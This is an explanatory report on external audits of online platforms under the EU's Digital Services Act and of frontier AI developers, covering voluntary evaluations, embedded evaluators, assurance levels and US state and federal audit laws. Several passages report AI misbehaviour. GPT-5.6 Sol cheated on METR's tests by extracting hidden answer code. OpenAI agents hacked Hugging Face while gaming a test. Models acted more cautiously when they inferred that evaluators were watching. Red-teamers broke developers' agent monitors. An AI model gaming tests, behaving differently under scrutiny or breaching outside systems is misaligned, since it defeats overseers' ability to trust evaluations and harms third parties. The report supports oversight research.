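In the first round of audits, auditors declined to give a conclusion on systemic risk at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was already investigating. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this to advice from the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms. The group told auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

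An auditor could still give a conclusion based on the available evidence and explain its limits, even if the Commission knows more. When auditors withhold a conclusion, the public and the Commission lose an independent opinion on the duties most in doubt. KPMG's percentages for 2025 imply that auditors reached no conclusion for four of 23 services on the duty to reduce systemic risks. Of the others, seven received a positive conclusion, ten a positive one with comments and two a negative one.

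One first-round auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the coalition's advice and gave X, formerly Twitter, the only negative conclusions on systemic risk that year. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed, but did not produce it.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the coalition. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating X. AliExpress was the only other service from the first round to change auditors.

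This looks like opinion shopping, because X could predict that BDO would follow the coalition's advice. But the act does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and nobody has published evidence of X's motive comparable to the email from TÜV SÜD's engineer before the Brumadinho collapse. BDO did not fully accommodate X either. According to KPMG, it gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although it reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

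### Benchmarks chosen by the platform

Under the Commission's regulation, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. An auditor can object that a benchmark is too weak, but if the platform has met it, the conclusion is still "positive with comments".

This matters less for simple duties, such as giving users a point of contact, than for systemic risk. A platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They did not propose a threshold for "critical impact" or identify a past launch that should have had a risk assessment. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks,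 which is much easier than deciding whether the platforms had judged those risks correctly.

Other researchers have similar complaints. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for failing to set criteria, testing too little and avoiding opinions on recommender systems. Auditors found all eight platforms in DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compliant with the duty to let influencers label paid content, even though the auditors seemed to understand that duty differently. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. These researchers worked from the published reports and did not repeat the tests, so they could show that methods were weak but not how often the auditors were wrong.

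The guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 now provide a common standard for protecting minors. Most platforms compared their own procedures with them in 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

Platforms also have some discretion over what their risk assessments cover. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X has published three yearly risk reports without assessing its chatbot Grok as a potential risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X's service or closely related to it. An auditor could have challenged the omission, but BDO had withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

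### Whether anyone used the platform audits

Some audit findings probably led platforms to fix breaches. Google (2025) published an audit of its app store with a separate category for breaches the company had fixed, either as promised in its reply to the previous audit or during the period under review. Across all platforms, the share of negative conclusions on the duty to give users reasons for moderation decisions fell from 26% to 5% in a year. The audits may well have contributed to this drop, but the Commission's investigations and another year of practice may have too.

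Other findings have not led to changes. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years in a row, but Pornhub still refuses to check the age of all its visitors. It argues that checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning, but auditors cannot impose fines or order changes.

The Commission has that power but seems to rely mainly on its own inquiries. It opened its case against X in December 2023, before any audit existed. By January 2026 it had started 15 investigations after sending platforms 58 requests for information, according to KPMG. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment. At the end of 2025, Temu had still not published an audit.

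Meta's most visible recent concession also followed an investigation. In November 2026 the Commission accepted its promise to let users report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in no more than two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. The Commission had made its own preliminary findings on the problem a year earlier, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*. No investigation is publicly known to have begun with an audit finding, though an audit could have influenced the Commission privately.

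According to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025), the Commission and national authorities compiled the most common dangers from the first round of risk assessments and audits into an EU report. The assessments and audits are long, legalistic and hard for the public to follow. In 2026 the news site Tech Policy Press built a searchable library of them that people can question through an AI assistant, to help journalists and researchers find what they need.

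## Voluntary external assessment of frontier AI

Unlike the EU's platform auditors, assessors of frontier AI mostly see only what the developer agrees to show them. State laws and an EU code are starting to change this, but the assessments published in 2026 were done mainly under private agreements.

The fullest public record comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, according to its list of updates, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses, though it still needs their permission to see unreleased models.

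### Testing a model before release

Assessors usually give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure skills that criminals could misuse, such as hacking, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. If the tests reveal a problem, the developer may add safeguards, disclose the problem or postpone the release.

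In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could send tasks to the finished model and to a version without the usual guardrails, and it could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its safety practices. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood this review to be a check for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

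In September, METR (2026) had ten business days to assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. It used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR did not check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, nevertheless says that external testing "produced findings consistent with" the company's own decision about AI research capabilities. That may be accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for the second opinion on the threshold that METR had declined to give.

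Public evidence that an outside opinion changed a release decision is hard to find. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. Developers may also have quietly postponed a model after a bad result.

In November the assessor METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for speeding up research. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that Anthropic could not be confident of this given METR's estimate. The estimate concerned a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. In September Anthropic had compared its own measurements with a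 sustained doubling of the pace of development. If that is the test, METR's best estimate was just below it and its upper estimate well above it, so the decision depended on how much doubt Anthropic was willing to accept.

### Reviewing the developer's own argument

Anthropic also writes risk reports, which argue that the danger from its models is low, and asks METR to review them. METR checks whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, rather than building its own case.

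METR's first such review, in October 2025, led to several rounds of revision on both sides. For the next review (METR, 2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the material included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

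The review that METR (2026) published in May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions were too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

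METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, and published both its original review and an updated one. This is good practice because if an assessor publishes only its opinion of the corrected version, readers never learn that the first version was inadequate.

Voluntary opinions can therefore be candid, but METR finished this one after Opus 4.6 was already public, too late to affect the release. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered events up to 15 July, and METR's reviews of two of its sections appeared on 20 October and 5 November. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not used it when the report came out, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

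### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, a model would need both exceptional skill at acting covertly and awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

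*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the safety case. They wanted to find out whether external review was useful and to recommend how to do it. Each worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they relied on what DeepMind had published.

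The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its logic step by step, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and wrote counterarguments. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly and releasing its tests, but found several gaps:

- DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.
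- The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- It did not say what would make the argument expire, although DeepMind was trying to improve some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacked.
- It was unclear whether the case had influenced the decision to release Gemini or was only a research exercise.

The reviewers' most important criticism was of DeepMind's assumption that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, which led DeepMind to conclude that an AI would need exceptional skill at acting covertly to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a software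 error sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes.

The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and DeepMind's argument was about deliberate harm, not accidents. But the CrowdStrike outage is a strong example of how a single change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage without anyone hiding anything.

The reviewers recommended that developers tell reviewers what decision a safety case supports, describe the system and where it will operate, and state how long the argument remains valid. They also recommended that reviewers do their own analysis of how harm could occur and compare it with the developer's. The team also tried a formal method for weighing evidence. The two people who used it found the exercise valuable, but its results were not directly useful.

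Without special access, the reviewers could find a weak premise but couldn't tell whether DeepMind had done the missing analysis and kept it private. METR, by contrast, could ask Anthropic such questions. DeepMind also drew this criticism because it had published its argument, and a more secretive developer would have avoided it.

### Assessors inside the company

Some risks arise before a model goes on sale, because developers use their newest models for their own research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined such risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR published, but none had editorial control, according to METR's summary.

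Assessors have also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and in October, a pair from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both cases.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later let them return, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

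In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools in October. Staff may speak to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. METR can publish its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

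METR is the only assessor with this much freedom. In the tier below, assessors see less but can publish without permission. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those banks, which can't dismiss their examiners, Anthropic has no legal obligation to keep METR.

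Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Faculty would not meet.

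OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The most detailed public terms are Apollo's, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but cannot ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

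Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, criticised these terms because OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and approves which researchers and documents are available to Transluce. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Thezvi welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they fell short of Altman's promise.

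Working alongside employees can also make an assessor less critical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, warned in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a desk and join the Friday drinks may come to see staff as friends. But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because getting a million documents is as useless to them as getting none. An assessor who stays away to protect its independence may therefore learn too little.

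### Who controls the terms

The companies did not offer all of this freedom at first. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

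Staff also need to feel free to talk to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which could make interviews less informative.

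Voluntary assessment has advantages. METR argues that it lets developers and assessors try out methods without the friction of formal oversight. The terms also changed quickly. Only four months after its restricted evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR won the right to publish findings from its work at Anthropic.

Disclosing incidents can also help a developer's assessment. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved inside the company, and METR counted this in OpenAI's favour, as a sign that OpenAI would notice worse problems. If a regulator could have fined OpenAI for the same incidents, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised it to share less, as patent lawyers did when written warnings could end up in court.

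In a voluntary assessment, the developer decides who the assessors are, what they examine and when their access ends. Anthropic stopped all external cybersecurity testing for a time after its models reached real systems during tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). By 31 August it had resumed testing with stricter requirements for outside parties. The pause was sensible because the tests had become dangerous, but a developer could just as easily stop testing to avoid bad news. Coverage is also incomplete, and xAI, for example, was not among the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report.

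### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence". It commits each company to four layers of control, which National Law Review sets out:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. This includes checking that they do not break into other systems.
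2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from both and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The fourth layer could make an opinion harder to ignore, because the opinion would reach directors as well as the managers who want to launch the product. But the accord does not specify what directors must do if the auditor finds a serious fault.

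The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". No agency supervises it or can punish a company for ignoring it. It sets no qualifications for auditors and no rules on their independence, and the companies don't have to publish the results. It also doesn't name a testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves.

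A company could satisfy the third layer with a friendly auditor and a two-week test whose results it never publishes. Still, all six companies have now accepted in writing that outsiders should check their safety controls, which will make it harder for them to oppose the principle later. The accord suggests that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

The government has been slow to share its own standards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government discussed its framework for reviewing frontier models with the companies in August. The following month, a group of organisations asked for the framework's release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

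### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues based their four assurance levels partly on a comparison with older industries. Food and aviation regulators rely on several layers of checks at different stages, because any single check can fail. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Security testers hired to break into a company's systems look for unexpected weaknesses instead of following a checklist. Financial auditing shows that outsiders can handle very sensitive information, but the Enron and Wirecard scandals show that auditors can fail when they depend on a few large clients.

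At the end of 2025, most assessors of frontier AI had only the access of ordinary customers. They typically tested one model at one moment and rarely examined how the company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn that such a test can be correct but misleading, because an assessor might find that the flagship product is safe while the company uses a riskier model internally. They therefore want auditors to judge the whole company, and each level brings the assessor closer to doing so.

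AAL-1 gives limited assurance about one system. The assessor tests several versions of the model, reads a small amount of internal material, and relies largely on the company's statements for the rest. An assessment at this level can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it will miss abilities that take skill to draw out and anything the company conceals.

AAL-2 also covers the company's practices. The assessor interviews staff in several departments, reads records of past decisions and repeats some of the company's own tests. It also confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. This can expose cherry-picked results and policies that staff ignore. The assessor still assumes that the parts it did not sample resemble those it did, and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

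At AAL-3 the assessor may examine anything, including the inner workings of every model, and monitors the company continuously. Someone other than the company must pay for the assessment. The assessor would detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but might still miss tampering with the monitoring itself.

At AAL-4, assessors assume that the company may be cheating. Several separate teams make unannounced inspections, check computer chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

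| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates depend on large investments soon, and the costs are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain from more demand for audits.

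METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. The newer arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI look closer to AAL-2, because assessors can see internal records and talk to staff. These arrangements are still well short of AAL-3, because Anthropic withholds details of its models' design and OpenAI selects much of what Apollo sees.

### Whether the tests keep up with the models

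Better access does not help much if the tests no longer work, and some are close to that point. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

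The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but an opinion that relies on the developer's own scores is a weaker check than a separate measurement would be.

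Models may also behave differently for an assessor. In August Transluce reported that leading models changed their behaviour depending on who they inferred the user was, even when the task was the same. The effect was small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed this, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer models' reasoning does not.

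Good results can be hard to interpret. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. It added that an ordinary pre-release test cannot determine whether this has happened, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Tests also become less reliable as AI systems grow more complicated. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that groups of interacting agents add many more sources of error. There are also too few qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since only someone with the same expertise can properly check the work.

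Chiodo would rely less on test environments and more on samples of what a model does when it does not expect scrutiny. Surprise visits to PIP's factory would have worked much the same way. Steinhardt objects that such samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. This is a serious limitation for the worst risks, because the first real case could be a disaster. Assessors will therefore probably need artificial tests even when they can't fully trust them.

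## Laws and bills on external assessment of frontier AI

In 2023, prominent AI scientists from the United States, China, Britain, Canada and Europe urged governments to require independent audits of frontier developers' information security and model safety. They also wanted developers to show regulators, before release, that a model would not cross agreed red lines, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but its auditors will check only whether the developer obeys the law and follows its own safety plan.

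The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also have an assessor judge whether the plan is good enough. California regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one, and the European Union relies on a voluntary code with some large exceptions. In all four cases the developer picks the assessor, and none sets up a common fund to pay assessors like the one in the Gujarat experiment.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act | EU code of practice |
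|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; takes effect in stages to 2029 | Bill | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| Who needs an assessment | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Developers with high AI spending | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| What the assessor judges | Compliance with the act and the developer's plan | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance; for the largest developers, also whether the risk is acceptable | The model's behaviour in tests |

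### Illinois: a yearly audit of the developer's own plan

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Akerman estimates that the rule covers perhaps a dozen companies.

Each company must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The plan must describe how the company judges whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it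 applies and how it decides on release. The state does not set the danger thresholds or approve the plan.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty to have a plan also starts in 2028, so the first auditors may have only a few months of legally required conduct to examine.

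The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the Illinois act does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. A developer can also replace an auditor after a critical report without explaining why.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. A company could argue that its documents are enough, but an auditor who sees only documents will struggle to find out if staff ignore them.

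The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer receives the report first and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details, though it must describe and justify what it removes. The officials who enforce the law may therefore see little more than the public does.

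A bad audit does not block a release or require the developer to fix anything. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own plan, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The developer can loosen its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The next auditor would then judge the developer against the looser plan.

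The act does not protect auditors from lawsuits, and its whistleblower rules cover only the developer's employees. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement has no explicit right to report an alarming discovery to the state.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, also had an audit clause at first, but legislators removed it before passage. The law still requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

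*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, but those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state currently relies much more on trust than on verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois audit as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York.

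The two laws that California passed in September 2026 regulate the assessors. From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit in the state without registering. According to Mondaq, an auditor registers by supplying a description of its services, any certifications and a standard operating procedure. This is more like joining a business register than passing an examination, so registration will not by itself show that an auditor is competent.

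AB 1405's rules on conduct are stricter than Illinois's. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would let someone check an old audit after an accident. A violation can lead to removal from the register and a referral to the attorney general.

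SB 813 adds an optional higher tier for auditors, the "independent verification organization". To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and explain its methods. The state can withdraw the status for reasons including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation must report yearly on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. The working groups that help identify the standards must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will help shape the rules for their own assessors.

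The bill's scope narrowed during its passage. In one version, an audit could check either compliance with state law or performance against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, a covered audit only assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so even a verifier with expertise in risk may spend the audit checking documentation.

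Under SB 813, a developer's main reward for an audit is that it carries limited weight in a lawsuit over harm. That weight depends on whether an audit took place, not on its result. A court would presumably read the report too, so a critical report could help the injured person. The bill also does not settle whether a court may count the absence of an audit against a developer. If courts do, California will have recreated something like the adverse inference that once pushed companies to buy patent opinions.

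Days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order to speed them up. The state must now publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027 instead of January 2028. Newsom also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stationing verifiers inside frontier companies and having them check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. The order also covers a "kill switch" for frontier models, which the government would verify. Requiring developers to accept such checks would probably take another law, since SB 813 expressly creates no duty to undergo an audit.

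Virginia has been more cautious. Its legislature told a joint commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Following the plan and making the risk acceptable

Suppose a developer's plan requires it to test each new model on questions about making pathogens, and to add strong safeguards if the model answers more than 80% correctly. Its latest model scores 74%. The company records the result, has the right committee review it and releases the model without the safeguards. An auditor in Illinois would correctly report that the company had followed its plan.

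Another assessor has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, so asks why the threshold is 80%. The assessor recruits 80 people with no laboratory training and gives half of them the model. With its help, 12 of 40 complete a difficult step in growing a virus, compared with 3 of 40 without it. The model already helps beginners considerably at 74%, so the threshold is too high. The developer passes the first test and fails the second, although neither assessor has made a mistake.

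Brazil's dam rules had the same gap before the Brumadinho collapse, because engineers could choose the minimum safety factor for liquefaction themselves.

Compliance audits are still useful. They can catch a company that skips a test because a rival is about to release a better model, or one whose managers overrule the safety committee without recording why. Their findings are also easier to check than judgements about risk, since two auditors can read the same records and compare their answers.

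If only compliance matters, developers have a reason to promise less. A promise to delay a model "if management considers the risk excessive" is much harder to break than a promise to delay any model scoring above 80%. Illinois makes it illegal for a developer to break its own plan, which could push careful companies towards vague plans. The state requires a plan to cover certain subjects, but a plan can cover a subject without setting a demanding standard for it.

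### The FRONTIER Act's two assessments

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both kinds of assessment. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the bill.

Developers would need a yearly compliance audit if they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The terms are close to those in Illinois, but the auditor would also have access to staff and systems. The federal government would set minimum requirements for the plans, which could make even a compliance audit more demanding.

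Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a federally licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether the company's plan, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and report at least every six months. The assessment would include models that the company uses only internally.

The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. If a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the break-even chance of catastrophe is 2%. An assessor who puts the chance at 0.1% would pass the model and one who puts it at 5% would fail it, and nobody has enough experience of such disasters to prove either of them wrong.

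The definition also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a model could pass even if most of the benefits go to the company and its customers while other people bear the risk. Regulators of nuclear plants and dams more commonly set a maximum level of risk, however profitable the facility is. Still, the FRONTIER Act requires the assessor to address the question that Illinois leaves to the developer.

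Each applicant for a licence would propose its own tests and methods, and the developer would choose among the licensed assessors, which leaves some room for opinion shopping. Applicants would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, but the bill leaves open, for later rules, whether an assessor that depends on fees from AI companies can qualify.

Several other provisions would make leniency riskier than it is in Illinois:

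- The assessor would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back an unwelcome one.
- The Commerce Department could order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. This comes close to the re-checks in Gujarat, although the bill does not require any to take place or make them random.
- An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

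The last provision would give an assessor a strong reason to speak up. It might also encourage the assessor to list every conceivable weakness, so as to be able to point to the right one later. The department would then need enough expertise of its own to pick out the serious warnings.

After each report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it planned to do, and the assessor would have a week to respond. The developer would then send the government a summary that included the assessor's response. It would also have to publish a redacted version of the main report, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. The bill does not directly require the developer to follow the assessor's recommendations, but the department could write rules on when correction is mandatory.

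The consequences are much harsher in an emergency. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. None of the state laws connects an assessor's finding so directly to a decision.

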